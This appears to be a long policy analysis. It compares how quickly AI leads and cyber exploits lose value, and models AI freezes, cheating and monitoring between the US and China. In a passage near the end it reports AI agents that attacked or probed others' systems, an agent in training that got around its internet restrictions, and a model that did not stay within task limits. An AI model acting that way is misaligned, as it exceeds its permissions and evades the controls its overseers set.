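AI leads and exploits both require constant reinvestment, and an owner that pauses will fall behind one that can keep investing. Smeets argues that a state should ideally produce cyberweapons on an assembly line, so that another is ready when one stops working. The leading AI laboratories already come close to this, with a new model every 51 days on average.

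The costs are very different, though. Stanford researcher Herb Lin points out in *Oft-Neglected Cost Drivers of Cyber Weapons* that a hundred copies of the same cyberweapon give a state no more military power than one copy, unlike a hundred tanks. Almost all of a cyberweapon's cost is research and development. Its owner can spread that cost over only a few targets, because a small change in a target's configuration can make the weapon useless. States also have to prepare routes into many systems they may never attack.

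AI laboratories also spend heavily on research, which Epoch AI named in April 2026 as the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable. But each extra copy of a model does extra work, and the same model can write software, answer customers and search for vulnerabilities, so a laboratory can recover its costs from far more users than the owner of an exploit can.

A lost AI lead is also harder to replace than a lost exploit. A state that loses its way into a phone needs another, but the new exploit need not be cleverer than the old one. A laboratory that rivals have matched can regain its lead only with a model better than any it has built before. Exploits cost roughly $1 million each in the Marine Corps simulation, while the leading laboratories are moving into data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars. Many governments can afford to keep replacing exploits, but few companies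 have the money to regain an AI lead repeatedly.

### Why secret exploits seem to outlast AI leads

If exploits last 6.9 years on average and followers match AI models after about six months, "perishable" seems to be the wrong word for exploits. Even if better measurement showed that the AI lag was a year, that would be only about a seventh of the exploits' average life.

However, the two figures are measured from different starting points. *Options for Persistence* distinguishes a single-use weapon, which stops working because its use leads to a patch, from a perishable one, which loses its effect even if nobody uses it. The 6.9-year figure is for exploits held mostly in reserve, whereas an AI lag is measured from the model's release, when customers start using it and rivals start studying it.

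Figures for exploits in active use are a fairer comparison. By one widely cited estimate, a zero-day attack lasts 312 days (about ten months) on average before anyone discovers it, with individual attacks lasting from 19 days to 30 months. The Marine Corps average of 229 days (about seven and a half months) also comes mostly from flaws that attackers had used. AI lags of four to seven months are still shorter, but the difference is no longer tenfold or more. The 312-day average is only a rough guide because it leaves out attacks that nobody ever noticed.

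An exploit can last surprisingly long in reserve, probably because there are so many flaws to find. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) cites a study of the three years to 2012 that counted more than 400 serious problems found in the Firefox browser and more than 800 in Chrome. Only 3 to 5 per cent of them were found independently by more than one person. Someone looking for any flaw in Chrome will therefore probably find a different one from the flaw a state is hiding. AI developers, by contrast, all work towards much the same abilities and check their progress on the same tests. A follower does not need to find the leader's exact method, since any method that produces an equally capable model ends the lead. Keeping an AI model unreleased therefore does much less to preserve its advantage than keeping an exploit unused does.

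### Comparing a lead with a whole cyber programme

A single exploit is a poor counterpart to an AI lead. A state that loses one of 20 exploits still has 19, whereas a laboratory that a rival catches has lost its whole lead over that rival. A cyber programme that keeps replacing what it loses is a closer match. When conditions are steady, similar equations describe both:

working exploits = exploits acquired per year × average life in years

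lead in points = points the leader gains per year × lag in years

The first equation gives about 12 working exploits with the Marine Corps figures, and the second gives a lead of about 8 points with the ECI figures. The owner has to keep adding exploits or points to stay at that level.

An AI lead and a stock of exploits are less alike if the owner stops developing new ones, because a stock can't fall below zero but a leader can fall behind its rival. After a year without new exploits, a state would still have about 87 per cent of its stock at the 2017 study's loss rate, or about 20 per cent at the Marine Corps rate. A laboratory that started 8 points ahead and made no progress for a year would be 6 points behind a follower that gained 14.

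An arsenal of exploits keeps its value when another state builds one of the same size, because both states can still break into their targets. Better defence by the targets can reduce that value. An AI lead disappears as soon as the rival catches up, even if both laboratories are more capable than ever. In this respect, an arsenal is comparable to an AI model's ability to do useful work, which remains after the lead is lost.

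### When to use an advantage that will not last

The owner of an exploit can wait for a more important occasion, but the software's maker may fix the flaw first. Axelrod and Iliev turned this choice into a formula. They assume that the owner knows today's stakes and the odds of various stakes in future years, but not when high stakes will come. The owner sets a threshold and uses the exploit only when the stakes reach it.

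Persistence, P, is the chance that the exploit still works next year if the owner does not use it now. Stealth, S, is the chance that it still works next year if the owner does use it now. A discount factor, w, reduces the value of later gains. With w = 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain today.

Let p be the chance that the stakes reach the threshold in a given year, and G the average gain when they do. With probability p the owner uses the exploit, gains G, and still has a working exploit next year with probability S. Otherwise the owner waits and still has it with probability P. If V is the exploit's total value, then

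V = p(G + wSV) + (1 − p)wPV.

Solving for V gives

V = pG / (1 − wP + pw(P − S)).

An exploit is worth less if it is likely to fail soon. Its value is the average gain per year while it works, divided by a number that grows with the chance that it will fail soon.

Axelrod and Iliev illustrate the formula with a fair die, so each year the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6. The table below applies the formula, with w = 0.9, to an exploit that usually lasts if unused but rarely survives use (P = 0.9, S = 0.1), and to an AI lead that is equally likely to last whether or not it is used (P = S = 0.8).

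| Use at stakes of at least | p | G | Value of the exploit | Value of the AI lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (always) | 1 | 3.5 | 3.85 | 12.50 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 4.0 | 4.22 | 11.90 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 4.5 | 4.48 | 10.71 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 5.0 | 4.55 | 8.93 |
| 5 | 1/3 | 5.5 | 4.26 | 6.55 |
| 6 | 1/6 | 6.0 | 3.23 | 3.57 |

The exploit's owner does best by waiting for a roll of 4 or higher, which gives a value of 2.5 ÷ 0.55 = 4.55, compared with 3.5 ÷ 0.91 = 3.85 for using it on every roll. Using the exploit on a 1 gains one point and leaves only a 10 per cent chance of still having it for a later 6. Waiting for a 3 or higher is almost as good, so the exact threshold matters less than skipping the lowest rolls.

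The owner of the AI lead should use it every time. Because P and S are equal, the term P − S is zero and the denominator is 0.28 at every threshold. Unlike an exploit, the lead lasts no longer if its owner waits, so each period without use loses that period's gain.

Only the figures within a column are comparable, because the two advantages operate on different timescales. If each roll of the die stood for a year, P = 0.8 would give the AI lead an average life of five years, which is much too long. If each roll stands for a month, the average is five months, close to the measured lags. A monthly discount factor should then be nearer 1. With w = 0.99, constant use is worth 16.8 and waiting for a 4 is worth 12.0, so constant use is still the best policy. An AI lead becomes more likely to end as it ages, but this doesn't change the best policy either, provided that using the lead doesn't affect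 when it ends.

A state that uses its AI lead constantly may still keep some of the gains after losing the lead. If it had the best bug-finding AI, for example, it could collect secret vulnerabilities and keep some of them for years after its rivals caught up, unless the rivals' models found the same ones.

### How well the formula fits exploits

The exploit's values of 0.9 for P and 0.1 for S are invented, but published lifetimes also suggest a high P and a low S. Ablon and Bogart's mean lifetime of 6.9 years implies a P of about 0.87. If the Marine Corps average of 229 days describes exploits in use, S is about 0.2. With these values, the best threshold is 3, which yields 4.85, compared with 4.28 for constant use.

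Waiting is more valuable when a few occasions matter far more than the rest, as they often do between states. Suppose the six faces of the die are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The owner of the exploit in the table should then wait for a 16 or a 32. Waiting is worth 18.6, compared with 11.5 for constant use. If the stakes never change, waiting gains nothing. Axelrod and Iliev give the example of criminals who profit from stolen credit card numbers and should use an exploit as soon and for as long as they can.

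The formula may also explain why states use hacking to spy more often than to destroy things. A quiet theft of documents is less likely to reveal the flaw than an attack that stops a factory, so S is higher for spying and the threshold for use is lower. Smeets thinks the short life of cyberweapons could explain this pattern.

Axelrod and Iliev apply their formula to Stuxnet, which disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. They reason that Stuxnet had low persistence, because it depended on four zero-days, and good stealth, because it stayed hidden for 17 months. The stakes were also high, so the formula favours early use, which is apparently what happened. This is weak support for the formula, because outsiders have to guess persistence and stealth, and they can guess values that fit what the attacker did. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that either low persistence or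 high stealth explains the frequent use of exploits in routine Chinese espionage.

The owner's estimates may be little better. Axelrod and Iliev say gains are especially hard to estimate because they include political effects, such as breaking a norm against sabotage. Their formula leaves out the other side's choices, although they suggest extending it to two sides that can attack each other.

When the search for flaws intensifies, owners of exploits have more reason to use them early. Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing market for zero-days to have this effect, because a flaw that others are likely to find is not worth saving. AI bug-finding could do the same. If it doubled the loss rate in the 2017 study, P would fall from 0.87 to 0.75. With S at 0.1, the best threshold would then drop from 4 to 3, closer to the policy for an AI lead.

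### When using an AI lead shortens it

Assuming that P equals S fits a laboratory that uses its best model in private. Releasing the model makes S lower than P, because release shows rivals what is possible and lets them train on the model's answers.

Copying a rival's model by training on its answers takes surprisingly little data. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to transfer much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1 to other models, and that the Chinese developer MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. On a test of difficult science questions, R1 scored 71.5 per cent. A 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model trained on R1's answers scored 62.1 per cent, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained the same way scored 33.8 per cent.

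It is less clear how much such copying helps followers at the frontier. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3 may have learned much of its general skill from Anthropic's models. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* concludes that copying contributed relatively little at most, and credits Moonshot's work on data, algorithms and training. If Interconnects is right, keeping a model private would do little to delay a follower as competent as Moonshot.

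In Axelrod and Iliev's table for P = 0.8, constant use is still best when S is 0.7. When S is 0.6, the owner should skip only the lowest stakes, and the benefit of doing so is tiny, 7.75 compared with 7.61. Waiting starts to make sense when S falls to about 0.68. With one-month periods, this means release would have to cut the lead's average life from five months to about three before the leader should hold back.

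Release can still hurt the leader. When S falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the value of constant use drops from 12.5 to 7.6. A laboratory therefore has reason to look for uses that reveal less, such as selling only to selected customers. A company with steady monthly sales gains little by waiting, but a government may care mostly about rare crises. With the payoffs from 1 to 32 and S at 0.6, the owner should wait for one of the three highest payoffs.

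Private use might make a lead last longer. A laboratory that uses its best model for AI research may improve faster than a rival without one, so S could be higher than P. Axelrod and Iliev did not consider this case, since using an exploit does not normally prolong its life, but their formula allows it. With P = 0.8 and S = 0.9, constant use is worth 18.4 instead of 12.5, and the laboratory would lose more by leaving the model idle than by using it.

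Open coercion could have the opposite effect, as China's experience with rare earths suggests. In September 2010 China controlled 97 per cent of world exports of these minerals, which manufacturers need for electronics and cars. It stopped exports during a dispute over a fishing captain whom Japan had detained. Japan released him within three days, but the stoppage led Japan, the United States and others to invest in production outside China. China lost part of its advantage as a result, even though its own mines worked as well as before.

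Axelrod and Iliev conclude that China should have saved this advantage for higher stakes, because it would probably have lasted many more years if unused. An AI leader that cut off another country's access to its models could provoke the same response. But the leader has less to lose by acting early than China did, because rivals are already trying to catch up.

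## Whether a leader with little time will accept limits

A government or laboratory that expects its rivals to catch up has three options. It can trade its advantage for an agreement while it still has something to offer, use it against them now, or try to keep the current ranking in place with a rule that binds everyone. All three depend on how a rival will behave once it is stronger, a problem political scientists have studied as a cause of war.

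### Promises from a side that is getting stronger

Because war is destructive, two states should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders sometimes fail to reach one. One of his answers is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later be strong enough to want different terms and nobody can hold it to its promise.

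In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable, such as territory, in every period. The rising state would win a war today with probability p₁ and a later war with the higher probability p₂. War costs the declining state *c*, and a discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, reduces the value of later gains. Once the rising state is stronger, it will demand as much as it can get without a fight. Even if it gave up everything in the first period, the declining state would do better to attack at once when

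δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)².

In this model, the declining state attacks because of "the peace it will have to accept" from a stronger rival, not because it expects an invasion later. Neither side misunderstands the other. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared that a stronger Russia would press harder in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany's leaders more willing to risk war, but that it didn't cause the war by itself.

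Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that the shift in power has to be both large and fast. Let *d* be the share of the prize that fighting destroys, and Δ the coming rise in the stronger side's chance of victory. If both states care enough about the future, war follows when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

Suppose fighting destroys 20 per cent of the prize, and the rising state's chance of victory is about to go from 30 to 60 per cent. If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 per cent of the prize. If it waits, it will have to concede 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, and keep 52 per cent, so it fights. If the rising state's chance were going to reach only 50 per cent, the declining state could keep 60 per cent by waiting, and it would not fight.

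Powell's condition depends on how much power shifts within one period, so the same shift spread over many years need not lead to war. Short AI leads make power shift quickly, but not necessarily by much. A six-month lead in today's models probably changes the likely outcome of a war between nuclear powers very little. Such a war would also be too destructive to meet the condition. If fighting destroys half the prize, Δ would have to exceed 100 percentage points, which is impossible.

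The threshold is lower for ways of using an advantage that involve smaller losses. If the losses are 5 per cent, a shift of just over 5 percentage points would be enough. But the winner of a war in Powell's model keeps its gains permanently, while a state that sabotages a rival or cuts off its access to technology usually only delays it.

### What a freeze is worth to each side

The value of a freeze depends on how fast the lead is shrinking. As an assumption for illustration, suppose the lead halves every four months, and measure its value in months of today's advantage. Without an agreement, the leader can expect a total of

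∫ 2^(−t/4) dt = 4 ÷ ln 2 ≈ 5.8 months,

with the sum running from today into the indefinite future. A freeze that held the gap at its present size for one year would add 12 months to that, so the leader would end up with about three times as much.

The leader needs the freeze quickly, because the lead keeps shrinking during the talks. If the talks take *n* months and the freeze then lasts five years, the total is 5.8 + 60 × 2^(−n/4).

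| Length of talks | Share of today's lead left at signing | Total value, in months of today's lead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 65.8 |
| 4 months | 50% | 35.8 |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 13.3 |
| 30 months, as for SALT I | 0.6% | 6.1 |

If talks took as long as those for SALT I, the freeze would add almost nothing. These calculations also leave out the potential benefits of better models, which a freeze would delay for everyone.

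The American lead over China has stayed at roughly six or seven months, rather than halving every four months, because American laboratories have kept advancing too. The illustration therefore applies to a leader that expects to be caught, since one that is confident of staying ahead has less reason to want a freeze.

If being behind harms the follower as much as being ahead benefits the leader, each month of the freeze gives the leader one unit of benefit and takes one from the follower. No length of freeze leaves both better off, so a deal fails if the two sides care only about rank. A follower that expects parity soon does better to refuse or stall.

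Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, point out that rising states in Fearon's and Powell's models have an interest in peace because it gives them time to grow stronger. They also note that Germany and Japan were weak but rising when they went to war in the Second World War, so a follower may not wait.

### What could bring the follower in

A shared danger can give the follower a reason to accept an unpaid freeze. Suppose each month of the freeze spares both sides a harm worth *h*, perhaps because they use the time to make later models safer. The follower still loses one unit of rank, so it accepts only if *h* is greater than 1.

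The leader can also pay the follower a monthly amount, *c*. The follower then gains when h + c > 1 and the leader gains when 1 + h > c, so any payment between 1 − h and 1 + h benefits both. With no shared danger, the only possible payment is exactly 1, which hands back everything the leader gets from the freeze. If *h* is 0.2, the payment can be anything between 0.8 and 1.2. Even a modest shared danger makes a deal possible, but the leader has to return most of the benefit of staying ahead.

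Fearon notes that in earlier centuries, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains to reduce the risk of a preventive attack. An AI leader could similarly offer chips, access to its models or a share of its revenue.

Some concessions make the recipient stronger, which recreates the commitment problem. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands that Stalin seems to have considered necessary for the defence of Leningrad, in large part because the Finns did not trust him to stop there. Powell describes later work by Fearon showing that such concessions need not lead to war if each one shifts the balance of power only slightly, because the two sides can keep adjusting. The danger comes from a single concession that shifts the balance a great deal, such as giving up a mountain pass.

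An AI leader can supply chips or paid access in monthly instalments and stop if the follower cheats. It cannot do this with a model's weights, because it cannot take back a copy once the follower has it.

Doubt about who will lead can also make limits easier to accept. First place on the ECI changed five times between November 2025 and April 2026, so a rule that restrains whoever is ahead would restrain several American laboratories in turn, and none of them could be sure the rule would leave it worse off. This argument is weaker between America and China, because China has been behind throughout the period Epoch AI measured, which began in 2023.

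Doubt can also prevent a deal if both sides are overconfident. Fearon writes that before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. The Japanese had better information but could not share it without giving away their plans. AI laboratories that keep their best models secret have a similar problem, because a rival that sees only their released models may underestimate how far behind it is.

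### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Its representative at the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. Inspectors would look for violations, and no country could veto the punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working.

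Five days later, the Soviet Union proposed the opposite order. States would ban nuclear weapons, destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, and then work out the controls. The commission endorsed the American approach that December, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, 38 months after Baruch's speech.

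Baruch's plan would have come close to freezing the two countries' nuclear rank, with the United States ahead. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its own bomb project while the United States still had bombs. Even after disarming, the Americans would still have known how to build them. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and could expect parity if he waited. The plan offered some compensation in peaceful nuclear technology, but evidently not enough.

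The case is consistent with the argument about followers but doesn't prove it, because Stalin might have refused foreign inspectors even if he had expected the American monopoly to last for decades. American officials also disagreed about how long it would last. General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years to build a bomb, while many scientists expected it to take about five. If a government believed Groves's estimate, it had little reason to concede much for a quick agreement.

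### SALT I and multiple warheads

The history of multiple warheads fits less well with the idea that a leader with a temporary advantage wants a freeze. A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. The United States first flight-tested MIRVs in 1968 and deployed them in 1970. The Soviet Union flight-tested its own in 1973 and began deploying them around the middle of the decade. If the idea were right, Washington should have pressed for a freeze on MIRVs during the SALT I talks.

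In 1970 the United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on missiles with multiple independently targeted warheads, but on terms that favored itself. The American version banned testing and deployment and required inspectors on Soviet soil. It would have left the United States with a tested system and the Soviet Union without one. The Soviet version banned production and deployment but permitted tests, so Soviet engineers could have caught up. Neither side accepted the other's terms, and the agreement of May 1972 limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile.

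The United States chose to use its lead in MIRVs. They were expected to get more warheads past missile defences, and they made up for the larger number of launchers that the agreement allowed the Soviet Union. Deploying them probably did little to change when the Soviet Union would deploy its own, and in that situation Axelrod and Iliev's formula favours immediate use. But Soviet missiles were larger and could eventually carry more warheads, and by the late 1970s American officials feared a Soviet strike on their own silos. Henry Kissinger, who had negotiated with Moscow as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world with MIRVs.

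A short-lived lead doesn't guarantee that the leader will want limits, because the immediate benefits can outweigh a danger several years away. The negotiators in the MIRV case also had more time than AI negotiators would have. The Soviet Union was five years behind the United States in testing MIRVs, and the talks took half that time. Talks of that length would last more than four times as long as an AI lead of six and a half months.

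### What American developers have proposed

Anthropic's chief executive wants a slower race that America still leads. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls on companies to take longer to align and safeguard their models, without halting training. He proposes three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
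2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He says coordinated pacing could provide that time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also supports restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorized training on American models' outputs.

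In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build it first. He proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still wants talks with China, along with continued export controls.

In a paper on two scenarios for 2028, Anthropic argues more bluntly that democracies must lead and should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up.

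This offer doesn't compensate China for staying behind, and the export controls make catching up harder. To accept it, Beijing would have to believe that reducing the shared danger was by itself worth giving up parity. As evidence of that danger, Amodei cites the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face and the growing use of AI to build its successors. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Mowshowitz is right to doubt this, the danger is greater than Amodei suggests, and both countries have more reason to slow down.

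American rivals found the proposal easier to support. OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed with it. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Clark reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior staff at the main Western laboratories, asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools "needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

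A company that would welcome a freeze on every developer can consistently refuse a pause that binds only itself. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities, and dropped an earlier pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Models hold first place for a median of seven weeks, so Anthropic may rarely have such a lead over OpenAI.

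### The American and Chinese governments

President Trump rejected the call to slow down, saying that America was ahead of China and needed to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari 2026, *AI slow down*). 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, had estimated the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

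Sacks argues that America must hurry because its lead is short, but by the calculations above, a short lead makes a freeze attractive. Both conclusions can hold if no agreement would bind China. The leader would then have to choose between racing and stopping alone, and it would lose a month of its lead for each month it stopped.

China's public objections are those of a follower that suspects the leader of trying to keep it behind. The Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", according to Alberto. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang had warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. Sharing the technology more widely would be a form of compensation, but Amodei's export controls are meant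 to prevent it.

In September 2026 the two governments agreed on something smaller, a channel for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. The channel doesn't change which country is ahead, so the follower can accept it without giving up its chance to catch up.

### Sabotage as the follower's alternative

A follower has reason to wait only if it expects to catch up. If it expects the leader to pull away for good, it becomes the declining side in Fearon's model and has a reason to act early. Its expectation depends on whether AI research makes leads grow.

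Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that any state making an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the resulting deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear standoff. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* also applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state builds an AI far beyond human ability, and argues that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

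A credible threat of sabotage could make the leader more willing to accept limits, because it would gain less from trying to break away. For the threat to be credible, the follower would need to know about the project in time and have a working way into it. An exploit used against a data centre would probably stop working soon afterwards, so the follower would want to save it for a project that threatened to end the competition. A leader that understood this might keep making smaller advances, expecting no response.

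### The cost of slowing down alone

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese AI would slow down too. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese laboratories could not follow American ones so closely. If American companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap might hardly change.

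Limits on computing power would shorten America's lead more. By the catch-up formula, halving America's compute advantage would shorten its lead by about 4.6 months on Ho and colleagues' main estimate of efficiency gains, and by less on MIRI's. Losing 4.6 months would remove a large part, but not all, of a six- or seven-month lead. ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that America could accept a slowdown because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. 80,000 Hours puts the ratio at about 16. Parrack also notes that China might pool its compute while American companies could not, that export controls might fail, and that America might lose its lead by accident. If copying contributed as little to Kimi K3 as Interconnects believes, delaying releases would slow Chinese developers less than ChinaTalk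 expects.

OpenAI's pauses in 2026 provide some direct evidence. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. In September, an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within the limits of its tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

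At the frontier's usual pace of 14 ECI points a year, two weeks of progress add about half a point, or roughly 7 per cent of the lead over China. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI gave it the highest score of any model that month. By December AISI had tested a stronger successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. A leading laboratory can evidently stop some of its work for a few weeks and remain among the leaders.

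The pauses don't show how far stopping for a year would set a developer back. Even the effect of these few weeks is uncertain, because most of the work on GPT-6 Astra was probably finished before August, so any delay would have affected later models. Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher ECI score than GPT-6 Astra by November, but nobody knows what OpenAI would have released by then without the pauses.

OpenAI was not entirely alone in pausing, either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks that summer. OpenAI stopped because its agents had attacked or probed other people's systems, so continuing would also have had drawbacks. It could also restart whenever it judged its safeguards good enough, which a binding agreement would not allow.

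## What a violator gains when leads are short

A company or state that has signed a binding agreement can't restart openly, as OpenAI could after its pauses, so it may be tempted to resume work in secret. Its gain depends on how fast it advances and how long the others take to react:

gain = rate of progress × (detection time + response time)

Detection time is how long the other parties take to discover a violation. Response time is how long they then need to confirm the finding, decide what to do and restart their own work.

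### A six-month violation

If two parties freeze their models at the same level and one secretly keeps improving its own at 15 ECI points a year, roughly the frontier's recent pace, it gains 7.5 points in six undetected months. That is close to the 8-point gap that Epoch AI measured between open-weight and closed models in May 2026. If the other party needs three more months to respond, the gain rises to 11.25 points. Nine months at 29 points a year, the faster pace that METR reported for Anthropic, would yield almost 22 points.

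A hidden project would probably be slower than an open one, because it would have fewer chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two AI powers and assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace. On that assumption, a project with a sixteenth of a leading laboratory's research compute would gain less than 2 points in six months.

What a violator gains also depends on which country cheats. The best Chinese model was about 8 points behind the best American one in May 2026. If a freeze had held both countries at those levels, a secret Chinese gain of 7.5 points would have brought China almost level, while the same American gain would have nearly doubled the American lead.

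### Why the head start lasts longer under an agreement

In an open race, a 7.5-point lead lasts about six months because rivals keep working. An agreement stops the rivals' work, so a violator's lead grows until they resume and can start to shrink only after that.

Suppose the violator stops when caught, and the others resume at the pace it had been keeping. They need as long to close the gap as the violator took to open it. If *g* is the monthly pace and *T* is detection time plus response time, the lead peaks at gT points and lasts 2T months in all. Its total value, in points multiplied by months, is the area of a triangle:

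½ × gT × 2T = gT²

With *g* at 1.25 points a month, a six-month violation gives the violator a total advantage of 45 point-months, and a twelve-month violation gives 180. Doubling the time before others respond therefore quadruples the total advantage.

If the violator refuses to stop, the others have to work faster than it does to catch up. They would also lack the help followers usually get, because a secret project publishes no papers and sells no access to its model. The measured lags of four to seven months all concern released models, so recovery from a secret violation could take longer. In Gan's model, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader, though Gan infers this share from other assumptions rather than measuring it.

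If two states agree to give up their secret exploits and one keeps some, the violator's stock shrinks slowly during the agreement, whereas a secret AI project's lead keeps growing. At RAND's collision rate, each hidden exploit has about a 94 per cent chance of going a year without others finding and disclosing the flaw. The agreement would hardly change that, because software makers and independent researchers would keep looking for flaws. After five years, about 74 per cent of the hidden stock would still be secret at that rate, or 48 per cent at the higher loss rate of 13.5 per cent a year.

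### Whether quick catch-up discourages cheating

If honest parties can recover within months, cheating is arguably less rewarding, because the violator risks exposure and a renewed race for a short-lived advantage. This argument assumes that a better model does not help its owner improve faster than the others, and that the violator can't do anything irreversible while it is ahead.

The opposing argument is that a few months could be enough. If a lead compounds by speeding up the violator's further progress, the gap can widen even after everyone resumes. For example, if a 7.5-point advantage raised the violator's pace by half, to 22.5 points a year, then one year after the others restarted, the gap would have doubled to 15 points. A violator might also use a temporary lead to disable its rivals' projects, which would not require compounding.

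How much a violator gains from a few months of cheating depends on how advanced AI is when the freeze begins. Gan models progress from an AI that automates machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. With Gan's parameters, the first six months bring about a tenth of that progress and the last six about 70 per cent, so a violator would gain far more from six months of cheating near the end than at the start.

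Even strong compounding doesn't guarantee that the violator wins, because it also helps an honest party with more compute. In one of Gan's scenarios, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until it ends. The follower overtakes the leader during the pause, but the leader still reaches the final stage first, in month 39.6. The follower's research runs at only 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same capability, so cheating would benefit the follower only if it could use its temporary lead before the leader overtook it.

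The argument that quick catch-up discourages cheating seems stronger for a freeze at today's level, since a 7.5-point lead is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It is much weaker for a freeze just below the point where AI can do most of its own research.

### How likely detection has to be

Gan treats secret work as a gamble. In the main example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if both comply. A violator gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side catches it in time and the race resumes. If *q* is the chance of being caught in time, cheating does not pay when

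1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5,

which means that *q* must be at least 0.32. When the honest side has 12 months to react, a monitoring system that takes 31 months on average to find a violation is good enough.

This standard is low because it only makes cheating not worthwhile on average. A government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. In the example, the most that either country would pay for monitoring would buy only a 49 per cent chance of catching a violation within the year.

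The time to react also shrinks during the pause. Chips keep accumulating while the models stand still, so a project that starts later has more compute and advances faster. The follower would need 12 months to reach the frozen leader if it started cheating on the first day, 8.6 months after a one-year wait, and 5.7 months after a two-year wait. Deterring it later therefore takes more monitoring, and from month 19 the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to month 32, and doubling it would rule the agreement out from the start.

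Rivals with similar resources have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring that follower would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. Reaction time shrinks because compute grows, so that result depends less on those choices. An agreement could slow the shrinkage by also capping chip production.

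### How soon others could find a hidden project

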